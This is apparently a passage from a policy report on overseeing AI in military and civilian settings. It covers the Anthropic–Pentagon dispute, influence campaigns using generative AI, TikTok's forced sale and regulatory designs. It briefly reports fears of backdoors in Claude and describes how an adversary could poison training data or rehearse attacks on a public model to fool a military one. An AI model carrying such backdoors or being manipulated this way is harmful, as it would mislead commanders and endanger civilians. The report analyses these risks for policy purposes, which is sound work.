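Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented Claude from recommending targets to an officer, because a person still approved the attack. Amodei also said the company had never objected to any particular military operation. The dispute was about surveillance and about weapons that act without a person, and both sides accepted AI influence on human targeting decisions.

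In his memorandum, Michael argued for the designation by warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also accused the company of seeking an "approval role" in operational decisions. In a later statement to the court, he said Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If this is accurate, it is the best reason for the Pentagon's concern, since a commander could hardly wait for a company to return a call during an attack. But the Pentagon could have refused that arrangement by buying another model.

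### Conflicting court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. By then the government had retreated from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier.

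A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao, one of the two judges in the majority, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had hostile states in mind, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

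Both orders can stand because the courts applied different laws. The courts disagree mainly about how far to defer to the government. Lin reasoned that all such models are hard to inspect, so that difficulty was no reason to single out one company. The appeals court left it to the Defense Secretary to weigh the risks of a new technology. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation, contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with interference in military procurement during a war.

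On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A win might not bring back much of Anthropic's military work. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest should follow by the end of the month.

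### Who should set the limits

On one reading of the dispute, Anthropic's contract terms had become a makeshift common regime. Its usage policies applied to both consumers and soldiers, though with different restrictions, and limited some military uses that no AI statute covered. But no legislature had approved them. The company's executives could change them, and during the negotiations had offered to drop most of the military restrictions. People near a target had no rights under the policies, and the company could not tell whether the Pentagon was complying.

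The public also had little opportunity to judge the terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Even people who agree with Anthropic's two limits have reason to worry about this arrangement, since another supplier could choose worse limits or none. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

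The opposing view is that a supplier must not decide which lawful actions a state may take. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses.

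In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue more generally that a state should control how its AI-supported decisions work, including which model versions it uses, what limits apply and who gives final approval. Even if a person approves every action, the state may lack this control, because the supplier's choices can determine which options that person sees. The supplier can also change the model, threaten to withdraw it or withhold records. Over time, officers may adapt their habits to what the model will and will not do.

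Wei and Shu's remedy is to make models replaceable. Software owned by the state would sit between the model and the officer, check the model's output, record what happened and require human approval before action. If a supplier withdrew, the army could substitute another model. The proposal is theoretical and promotes their own design. Some of the dangers they describe do not apply to Claude Gov, which Anthropic cannot update or withdraw remotely. Switching suppliers would also not help much with a problem that competing models share, such as a tendency to agree with the user.

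The Trump administration has adopted much of this view. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* told agencies to ensure that no company could disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is sensible even for someone who sides with Anthropic, because a test result means little if the supplier can change the system afterwards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes contract termination as the backstop, and quickly approving competing suppliers as protection against dependence on one company. According to Mondaq, the memorandum also tells agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. That could discourage suppliers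 from raising legitimate concerns.

So little law addresses AI advice to commanders that "all lawful uses" allows almost any decision-support system, which weakens the case for that standard. The Pentagon's demand also came from a memorandum by Hegseth, and Congress had not voted on it. If Congress had put Anthropic's two limits into law, the company would not have needed to negotiate for them, and the Pentagon could not have called them a private veto.

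Suppliers could still contribute their knowledge of how their models fail. Amodei defended the limits partly on those grounds, citing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Congress could require suppliers to disclose these to military buyers and testers without letting suppliers approve or forbid operations. A similar duty could apply to sales to shops and banks.

European law would not have given Anthropic more support. Constantin notes that a European developer refusing a military use would have to rely on its contract, because the AI Act would give it no regulator to appeal to.

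### How civilian rules reach military AI

Civilian law can affect armies even when it exempts them. *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes three ways this could happen.

Civilian regulation could affect military AI in three ways. First, it could change the market. Rules on general-purpose models could change what developers offer to everyone, and competition authorities could break up a major supplier. Regulation could also affect what data is available and which problems skilled AI workers want to work on. Second, courts could interpret civilian law in ways that limit AI in domestic counterterrorism or make someone liable for harm outside military operations. Third, regulation could add costs and security risks. Suppliers might have to follow several incompatible standards,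 and an enemy could use a government register of models to learn which model a military tool runs on.

Cheverton, who worked for Britain's Ministry of Defence for fifteen years, wants defence officials to help write civilian rules so that the rules do not deprive armies of useful technology. PrimerAI, an AI company with defence customers, sponsored the report, which may help explain its emphasis on lost capability. But civilian rules can also make military AI safer. If a civilian rule led developers to correct their models' overconfidence, armies would benefit without any military regulation.

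Cheverton also favours some sharing, urging armed forces to align their technical standards with civilian ones where possible and to adopt civilian tools for assessing risk and safety, mainly because this would save money. This is useful support for common testing because Cheverton's main concern is military capability.

Cheverton's argument is mostly about what could happen, and the effect probably varies with the size of the customer. The Pentagon can get a version of a model with different safeguards, while a small army that buys the commercial product will get whatever the civilian rules require, including refusals that may obstruct its work. The Anthropic case gives some support to the point about workers, because employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it.

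### The case for separate military models

Some critics want to stop armies from using commercial models at all. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker made the best-known case for this in *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They argue that the debate over dual-use models focuses on whether AI could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and neglects AI's current use in surveillance and targeting.

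Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models learn from personal information, and that developers cannot reliably prevent that information from contributing to surveillance or targeting. Because these models are widely available, hostile states and armed groups can use this capability too. They also argue that commercial models give enemies new ways to attack an army. An enemy could plant misleading material on websites that developers use for training, or practise on the public version of a model before trying to fool the military one. The researchers conclude that it may be necessary to keep both military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

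One objection to separate military models is that armies would get worse ones. Training a leading general-purpose model is very expensive, and few governments could match the companies that do it. A weaker model could misread more intelligence reports and so endanger more people near targets. Commercial models also have many users who find and publicise their faults, while a secret military model would have few users and almost no outside critics.

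Separate military and civilian models are more practical for narrow tasks than for conversational systems whose arguments might sway an officer. An army that wants software to identify vehicles in drone footage does not need a general-purpose model. It could train a small model on images it has checked, and testers would find that model easier to examine because it does only one thing. Summarising thousands of foreign-language messages or answering an officer's questions requires a broad command of language, which gives commercial models a large advantage.

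Separation could also leave military models with fewer safeguards. A developer that sells to the public has to consider regulators, lawsuits and its reputation, and military customers benefit from some of the resulting safeguards. A model built only for an army would lose that benefit unless the army imposed equivalent requirements. Full separation would weaken the case for common rules on models but make good military rules more urgent.

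Sharing a supplier also exposes civilians to government decisions. Constantin writes that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access overnight. A separate military model would not necessarily have prevented this, because a government can also restrict a civilian product.

The Pentagon has moved towards partly separating the models it uses from civilian ones. Claude Gov is a separate product made by a commercial developer, and in September 2026 officials described the first deployments of leading models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Such a model may differ enough from the commercial version that civilian tests no longer predict its behaviour, yet still share many of that version's faults.

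Testers could compare the military and civilian versions by giving both the same unclassified questions, some phrased neutrally and some suggesting a wrong answer. They could measure how often each version accepts the wrong answer and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the results were close, regulators could rely on civilian tests for more of their work on military models. Each version would need its own tests if the results were far apart, even if both came from the same company.

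## State influence campaigns on consumer platforms

Armies and intelligence agencies sometimes try to influence civilians directly, through social media accounts, news sites and chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" that conceal who is behind them. An operation run by a military body is both military and civilian, because it targets people using consumer products. Neither kind of oversight fits it well, since military law deals mainly with attacks and consumer law with businesses.

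### The Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines

In spring 2020 the US military began a secret campaign to make Filipinos distrust medical aid from China, including masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) identified at least 300 accounts on Twitter (now X) that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. The accounts posed as Filipinos and spread the slogan "China is the virus" in Tagalog. The military later extended the campaign to Central Asia and the Middle East, where posts told Muslims that the vaccine contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied. People probably wrote the posts, since ChatGPT did not exist yet, but the platforms' recommender systems helped determine who saw them.

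The Pentagon was partly responding to Chinese officials, who had suggested without evidence that an American soldier brought the virus to Wuhan. A senior officer involved told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud."

Nobody measured the campaign's effect, and Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether they led to any deaths. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but doses were scarce, and an earlier controversy over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary of vaccines. The fake accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, so they probably explain little of the low vaccination rate. Still, they disparaged the main vaccine available during an epidemic, and even a small effect could have caused deaths.

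At least six senior State Department officials objected to the Pentagon's covid propaganda campaign, but a secret order that Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed in 2019 allowed commanders to bypass them. In the same year, Congress explicitly authorised clandestine influence operations outside war zones. Facebook's staff easily identified the military's accounts and warned the Pentagon in summer 2020. The Pentagon promised to stop the campaign but did not. It ended only after Facebook complained to President Biden's National Security Council, which ordered a halt in spring 2021, although some deceptive posts continued into the summer.

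The Pentagon later tightened its rules. Commanders must now work closely with US diplomats in the target country, and the policy restricts messages aimed at whole populations. An internal audit criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue such influence work.

The Pentagon privately admitted to the Philippine government that it had questioned the vaccine's safety and had made "some missteps", according to Reuters' *US admits to spreading anti-Sinovac propaganda in Philippines during Covid-19* (2024). A Pentagon spokesman denied that the military was responsible for the specific posts Reuters published, and would not say whether contractors were. A Philippine senator who led an inquiry wondered whether her country had any legal recourse. It probably has little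 in US courts, where the US government is immune from most claims that arise abroad. The law of armed conflict did not apply, because the United States was not at war with the Philippines.

### Campaigns with generative AI

On 23 June 2025, during a twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. While the strikes were apparently still under way, an account on X posted an AI-generated video of the prison's entrance exploding, and several international news outlets republished it as real. Related accounts then told people in Tehran that the area was safe and urged them to go and free the prisoners.

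*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) traced these posts to a network of more than 50 fake profiles, which the researchers named PRISONBREAK. The network also spread a fake AI-generated performance by three dissident singers, with the words of a protest song changed into a call for revolt. The researchers concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, most likely ran the network. Their evidence includes the timing of the posts, which suggests that the operators knew about the strike in advance, but it does not prove who ran the network. According to Dawn, Israeli newspapers separately reported on Israeli-funded Persian-language campaigns that used fake personas and AI.

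The campaign failed to bring a crowd to the prison. One appeal got 46,000 views and the rest got almost none. If the campaign had succeeded, it would have sent civilians to a place Israel had bombed minutes earlier. The law of armed conflict requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, and this duty might cover such an appeal. But the same law generally permits propaganda, and lawyers disagree about whether online messages count as military operations.

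The Pentagon seems to have moved from fake personas to paid advertising. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) examined seven news sites that General Dynamics IT was advertising on Google, but cautions that the advertising does not prove who commissioned or edited the sites. Posts from the sites' X accounts had over 67 million views in total. One Spanish-language account, Entorno Diario, had 56 million views on 227 posts, or about 250,000 per post, while its English counterpart averaged about 18 views per post. The difference suggests that somebody paid for the Spanish-language audience.

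The sites' reporting was mostly accurate. In a sample of 42 Entorno Diario articles, DiResta found only one major error. The slant came from which stories the sites chose and how they framed them. About 70% of the 553 articles DiResta recovered mentioned China, and none seemed to present its role in Latin America favourably. The sites disclosed that the US government funded them, but readers who saw only a promoted post would not have seen the notice.

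Some of this newer material is AI-generated. One site used an AI newscaster on Instagram. For *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America*, Biddle (2026) ran articles from a newer site, La Tilde, through AI-detection software, which flagged several as AI-written. A defence official told Biddle that a US special operations command runs La Tilde. The military's broader command for the region denied any connection with the site.

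Sixty-seven million views do not mean that anyone changed their mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign of Chinese origin against US data centres and reports no evidence that it spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Experiments on chatbot persuasion suggest that a campaign that argued with people one at a time might do better, but these cases provide no evidence of that. The objection to state campaigns therefore rests more on the deception and the possible harm than on any measured effect.

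### Who could stop a campaign

| Who | What they can see | What they can do | Why they may not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency and its government | The purpose, budget and orders | Refuse approval or end the campaign | They may want it to succeed |
| The model supplier | Prompts and answers on its own service | Ban the user | It cannot see downloaded models or some military versions |
| The platform | Accounts, advertisements and how far posts spread | Remove or label them | It may not know the sponsor, or may avoid a conflict with a government |
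| Researchers and journalists | Public posts and technical traces | Publish their findings | They have no power to compel anyone |

An officer involved in the vaccine campaign told Reuters that its planners were not looking at it from a public health perspective. Because the campaign was secret, health officials elsewhere who might have objected did not know about it.

Model suppliers now actively look for influence campaigns. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported that an Iranian operation had used ChatGPT to write under the names of seven invented journalists and had placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to Radio Svoboda (2026). Anthropic (2026) publishes similar findings to help other developers and governments. But no law specifies which campaigns either company must look for, and both sell to governments. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude Gov, so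 it can much more easily catch an Iranian propagandist on its public service than an American one on its military service. An American campaign is plausible, since The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a document in which US Special Operations Command sought AI to "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments".

A supplier also cannot ban users of a model that anyone can download. A Jerusalem Post summary of a New York Times investigation from September 2026 describes state-backed Chinese and Iranian groups and two Israeli firms that used such models to run thousands of fake accounts. The models worked as agents, opening accounts and posting without step-by-step instructions. One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, said it had bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked, and that it was doing defensive research.

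That leaves much of the work to platforms, whose rules mostly concern fake accounts. X removed the accounts from the vaccine campaign only after Reuters asked about them in 2024. Researchers also had to alert X to PRISONBREAK. According to the AI Incident Database, they did so on 30 September 2025, about three months after the prison posts. Rules on fake accounts do little about a real advertiser who pays to promote mostly accurate articles. Meta flagged several of the Pentagon-linked sites' advertisements for lacking a required disclaimer, and Google's public archive showed who paid for others. X has no comparable archive, which is one reason the European Commission fined it.

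The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further than most laws, because it requires the largest platforms to consider deliberate manipulation of their services through fake or automated accounts in their risk assessments. This duty applies no matter who runs the accounts, so a regulator need not prove that an army is behind them. But it concerns risks in the EU, and would have done little to protect Filipinos or Iranians. The ban on manipulation in the EU's AI Act is even less helpful, since a European army could argue that its propaganda software falls under the military exclusion.

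Consumer chatbots can also fail to identify a campaign's sponsor. Grok, X's chatbot, replied about 31 times when people asked it to check Entorno Diario's posts. In the replies DiResta reviewed, Grok assessed individual claims but never mentioned that the US government funded the site. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) adds that chatbots sometimes link to material from foreign influence operations. A test of a chatbot's factual accuracy would not reveal its failure to identify sponsors, because a campaign's claims may be true.

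A rule against concealment would suit these cases better than a test of truth. It could require platforms to name the funder in each promoted post, without judging whether the post was accurate or fair to China. It would work on contractors who advertise under their own names. It would not deter the operators of PRISONBREAK, who had every reason to break it, so someone would still have to find them.

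International talks have a similar gap. In the SIPRI report *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) list influence operations among the misuses of civilian AI. One of their examples is a fake audio recording that appeared just before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. They note that the negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely avoided the question of how states might weaponise civilian AI, because military uses were outside their mandate. The talks on military AI covered only systems developed for armies, so a propaganda campaign that uses a commercial chatbot can fall outside both sets of talks.

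Boulanin and colleagues recommend "responsible innovation", in which developers look for possible misuse early and try to prevent it. They accept that companies will not do enough voluntarily and call for governments to set minimum standards. But they define misuse as a use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable. This covers Iranian propagandists' use of ChatGPT against OpenAI's wishes, but would not cover an army's use of a model that a company knowingly sold it for writing propaganda. Rules for state campaigns would therefore need a definition that doesn't depend on the supplier's intentions.

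### TikTok and foreign control

The United States applied national security law to TikTok's consumer recommender system. The app belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company, and US officials feared that the Chinese government could collect data on Americans and quietly change what they saw. Officials quoted in Fortune (2025) warned that such changes would be hard to detect. The government conceded in court that it had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated TikTok's feed in the United States.

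In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It bars app stores and hosting companies from supporting an app controlled by a "foreign adversary" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The law names TikTok and ByteDance, and lets the president add other large platforms under certain conditions. An owner can avoid the ban by selling the app, but the president must determine that the sale ends the adversary's control and rules out cooperation with the former owner on running the recommendation algorithm.

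The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as applied to TikTok on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban took effect. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the justices applied "intermediate scrutiny", a moderately demanding test for laws that affect speech, because they saw the law's target as foreign control and not any particular message. The Court relied on the risk to the data of about 170 million American users. Because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, it did not decide whether the fear of manipulation could also justify it. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this restraint, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". The ruling leaves largely open whether a government may restrict a recommender because of how it influences people.

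President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law, and TikTok's US business moved to a new joint venture in January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX each own 15%. Caixin Global (2026) describes MGX as backed by an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% stake that counts as control under the law. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold another 30.1%. Most of the seven board members are American.

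According to Fortune (2026), TikTok's US venture stores Americans' data with Oracle, reviews the app's code, sets its moderation policies and retrains the recommendation algorithm on US data. But ByteDance apparently still owns the algorithm. Trivium China (2026) cites a memo in which TikTok's chief executive said that ByteDance would license it to the venture for a fee. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a hawkish US think tank, makes the same point and adds that TikTok had retrained its software on American data before. An ongoing licence seems to conflict with a law that rules out cooperation on the algorithm, although a licensee that fully controlled its own copy could argue otherwise.

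Independent checks on the algorithm are weak. Oracle secures it and helps review the code, but also owns part of the venture. Unlike the DSA, the 2024 law does not require outside audits of the ranking. Congress can ask questions, and a House committee scheduled a public roundtable for 15 December 2026 on possible Chinese influence over the algorithm, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026). TikTok had unexpectedly withdrawn from an earlier session where its US security chief was due to appear. *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (Rozen, 2026) had reported that this testimony was planned for September.

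National security law gave the US government the power to force a foreign owner to sell an app because of what the owner might do, a power no consumer regulator had. But the legal test was who controlled the app, not whether it harmed its users, so a Chinese-owned app that ranked posts impartially would fail, while an American-owned one that secretly favoured a political party would pass. The law also does not give users an explanation of the ranking or a way to turn off profiling. The Pentagon-linked news sites would not violate it, since no foreign adversary controls them.

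Techdirt, a technology blog that opposed the ban, argues that Trump in effect handed control of the app to political allies. It offers no evidence that the new owners have changed the feed for political reasons. But if they did, the law that forced the sale would provide no remedy, because it guards only against foreign governments.

### Security agencies and civilian speech

Many people would oppose a unified regime because it could give security agencies a say over what civilians may post and read. These agencies work in secret and can describe a wide range of opinions as threats. Some also run their own influence campaigns, which would make them poor judges of other people's. Plummer would prohibit AI-driven deception campaigns and synthetic personas, but also warns against using military AI for domestic control.

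In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the president declassified intelligence files describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate, Călin Georgescu. The files did not publicly prove that a foreign state had run the campaign, and voters could not fully examine the evidence used to annul the result. But neither the platform nor the electoral authorities had dealt with the campaign before people voted, which shows why governments want intelligence agencies involved.

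Courts give some protection against official pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. But coercion is difficult to prove. Less than a month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court dismissed a suit by people who said officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about covid and elections. It ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown both that officials had caused the removals and that they would probably cause more.

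The opposite fear is that separate regimes would leave no one responsible for countering state campaigns, and this has become more realistic in the United States. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and closed a State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation, which it accused of censoring Americans. After lawsuits and congressional investigations, Stanford University had already cut back the research group that helped expose the Pentagon's fake accounts in 2022. Worry about official control of speech thus led to cuts among the people able to detect state campaigns, both foreign and American.

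Giving security agencies power over speech seems more dangerous than most of these campaigns, given how little effect anyone has measured from them. But governments can use the agencies' knowledge without giving them that power. Intelligence officers are good at finding out who runs an account, and they could pass their evidence to a civilian regulator. The regulator could order a platform to label or remove the account for hiding its sponsor, whatever its opinions, and the owner could appeal. The DSA already lets a civilian body, the European Commission, require the largest platforms to take measures for up to three months during a serious threat to public security or health.

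This arrangement would work only for other countries' campaigns, because an intelligence agency is unlikely to report its own government's. Reviewers from outside the military, with security clearances, would have to examine a government's own campaigns. They would also need firm rules, such as a ban on false claims about medicines. The Pentagon's current restrictions are internal policy. Esper removed the diplomats' veto with a secret order, and a later defence secretary could undo the restrictions the same way.

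## Choosing between one body, separate bodies and common standards

A government that wants to oversee AI influence has to assign four jobs: writing the rules, testing systems against them, investigating harm and punishing violations. It could give one body all four jobs in both military and civilian settings, or divide them among several bodies. Governments have tried several of these arrangements in other fields, with mixed results.

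### Four designs

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who investigates | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator, one rulebook | The regulator, under a single statute | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator, which can fine companies and suspend an army's software |
| One regulator, two rulebooks | The legislature, in a civilian part and a military part | The regulator, with a security-cleared unit for military systems | The same two units | The regulator, with different powers in each part |
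| Separate regulators, common minimum | The legislature writes the minimum and each regulator adds detail | Each regulator, perhaps with a shared laboratory | Each regulator | Each regulator |
| Separate regimes that share information | Each regime on its own | Each regime | Each regime | Each regime |

Suppose testers find that a popular general-purpose model agrees too readily with its users. A lender uses the model to advise people on loans, and an army uses it to summarise intelligence for targeting staff.

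A single regulator with one rulebook could order the lender and the army to correct the fault by the same date. Neither could claim the fault was another agency's responsibility. But a deadline that suits the lender could deprive the army of a useful tool during a war, or let it use a dangerous one for months.

A single regulator with two rulebooks could treat civilian and military users of the same model differently. The civilian rules might forbid a lender to use the model until the developer fixed it, while the military rules might let a senior commander keep using it after accepting the risk in writing.

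A common minimum standard might require everyone who deploys AI to tell users about known faults and keep a record of how those faults were handled. A consumer regulator would enforce the standard against the lender and a military regulator would enforce it against the army, and each could add stricter rules. Somebody outside the army would need the power to act if the military regulator ignored the standard, or the standard would be only advisory.

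Fully separate regimes would depend on each regulator warning the other about faults. A consumer regulator has little reason to hide a fault, but an army might want to keep it from an enemy or exploit it in an enemy's systems. In a similar case with ordinary software, the US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool around it. The tool leaked in 2017, and hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Separate regimes would therefore need a legal duty to share information about faults, and someone outside the army to decide on exceptions.

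### Trade-offs of a central body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade and environmental treaties to consider whether countries should put AI under one international organisation. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree and think much depends on the details. Some of their arguments apply just as well within one country, while others depend on states' freedom to refuse a treaty.

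Efficiency is one argument for a single regulator within a country. Separate organisations each have to hire scarce machine-learning experts, and poorer states and civil society groups struggle to take part in every forum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing general-purpose models takes 20 specialists and that testing finished systems takes another 30 each for military and civilian settings. Two separate regulators would need 100 specialists, and a merged one would need 80. But two regulators that shared a laboratory for testing models would also need only 80, so efficiency is a better argument for shared testing than for a single regulator.

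A central body can also have more political power. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules, according to Cihon and colleagues. Separate bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacement chemicals that are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to agree on a correction.

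Two domestic regulators could make a similar mistake if one pressed a developer to make its model express more doubt and the other wanted quick, firm answers. But a domestic regulator's power comes mainly from its statute, budget and political support, so responsibility for shopping chatbots would not make it as powerful as a defence ministry. Combining military and civilian oversight could even weaken consumer protection, because officials who needed the army's cooperation might avoid writing consumer rules that the army disliked.

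Slowness is less of a problem within a country than in international negotiations, because a legislature can decide by majority vote and does not need every ministry's consent. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the round of talks that began in 1986.

Brittleness, however, is as serious a problem within a country as between countries. A central institution can fail to adapt, or an industry can capture it, and any failure then affects everything it oversees. If the US privacy oversight board had also regulated chatbots, for example, consumers would have lost their regulator when the Trump administration dismissed some of its members in January 2025. Dividing oversight among many bodies doesn't fully prevent capture, though, because powerful interests can afford to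 lobby all of them.

Treaties also usually need weaker rules to attract broad participation, because strict rules drive some states away. Cihon and colleagues cite the Paris climate agreement, whose negotiators limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A defence ministry can't opt out of a statute as a state can stay out of a treaty, but it can demand an exemption as a condition of the government's support. One rulebook strict enough for consumer protection would therefore probably acquire a wide military exemption, as the EU's AI Act did. For treaties on military AI, Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal to negotiate testing, liability and limits on use separately, so that powerful states could accept some without accepting all. A short set of common minimum standards applies the same idea within a country.

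Forum shopping means choosing whichever institution suits one's interests. Rich countries, for example, moved negotiations on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the World Trade Organization, over the objections of developing countries. Within a government, an agency can forum shop by describing border control as national security or by asking another department to do work that the agency's own rules forbid. Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act addresses the second tactic. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), the bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to profile people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, including when it gives other federal agencies logistical, intelligence or operational support.

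Forum shopping can also be useful. Campaigners against landmines gave up on a stalled forum and obtained a ban through the Ottawa Treaty. A person who cannot challenge a targeting system in court might get further with a data protection regulator. If one body handled everything and did it badly, that person would lose this option.

Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend first monitoring whether existing institutions avoid contradicting one another, coordinate and fill gaps. Domestic oversight of AI influence fills gaps poorly. Nobody has clear responsibility for a government's own propaganda on consumer platforms, and police who borrow military software may be unable to obtain the records they need to comply with civilian law.

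### Fragmentation and types of system

Some people think governments should stop pursuing common AI rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that hopes of globally coherent rules ended in 2025, because the EU, China, US states and dozens of countries were writing incompatible ones. On this view, governance will develop where organisations use AI, such as in banks, clinics and city governments, and the companies that learn to work with different rules will shape the technology's future.

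This is a reasonable argument for writing targeting rules in defence ministries and lending rules in financial regulators. It is less reassuring for people whom no regulator protects. A company can hire lawyers to deal with several sets of rules, but a family living near a target cannot choose which set applies to it. The article also distinguishes the adoption of AI from infrastructure such as chips and data centres. General-purpose models are arguably like infrastructure because many different users depend on them. Someone could therefore accept fragmented rules on use and still want common rules on models.

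Wood and colleagues would divide the subject by type of system. They sort military AI into four broad groups: decision support, weapons, support for operations such as logistics, and office work. Even these groups are too broad for one set of criticisms. Decision support, for example, includes both processing intelligence and nominating targets, which raise different problems. More broadly, they quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre to argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which has no single regulator for all its uses.

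A regime built on this idea might have separate rulebooks for face recognition, ranking systems and chatbots, each covering both soldiers and civilians. Face recognition shows the appeal, because a tester would want to know how often a product confuses two people whether an army or a police force uses it. Clearview AI says it has collected 10 billion images of faces, including 2 billion from Russian social media. It has offered its services to Ukraine, and police forces have used the same product.

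However, many products combine several types of system. Palantir's MetaConstellation analyses images, reads text and answers questions, so it might come under all three rulebooks. Wood and colleagues also acknowledge that people can rarely judge whether a use is permissible from the system alone, because the context usually matters more. A false match that locks someone out of their own phone is much less serious than one that puts them on a target list, which could kill them. The type of system is therefore a good guide to which tests to run, but the number of acceptable errors has to depend on the setting.

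### UK data protection law

Britain has long experience of one regulator with several rulebooks. Fears about computerised records led to its first Data Protection Act, in 1984, which created a registrar to supervise such records. Parliament passed the present Act in 2018, when Britain was adopting new EU privacy rules. EU law did not cover national security, so Parliament wrote separate rules for the intelligence agencies, drawing on a Council of Europe treaty.

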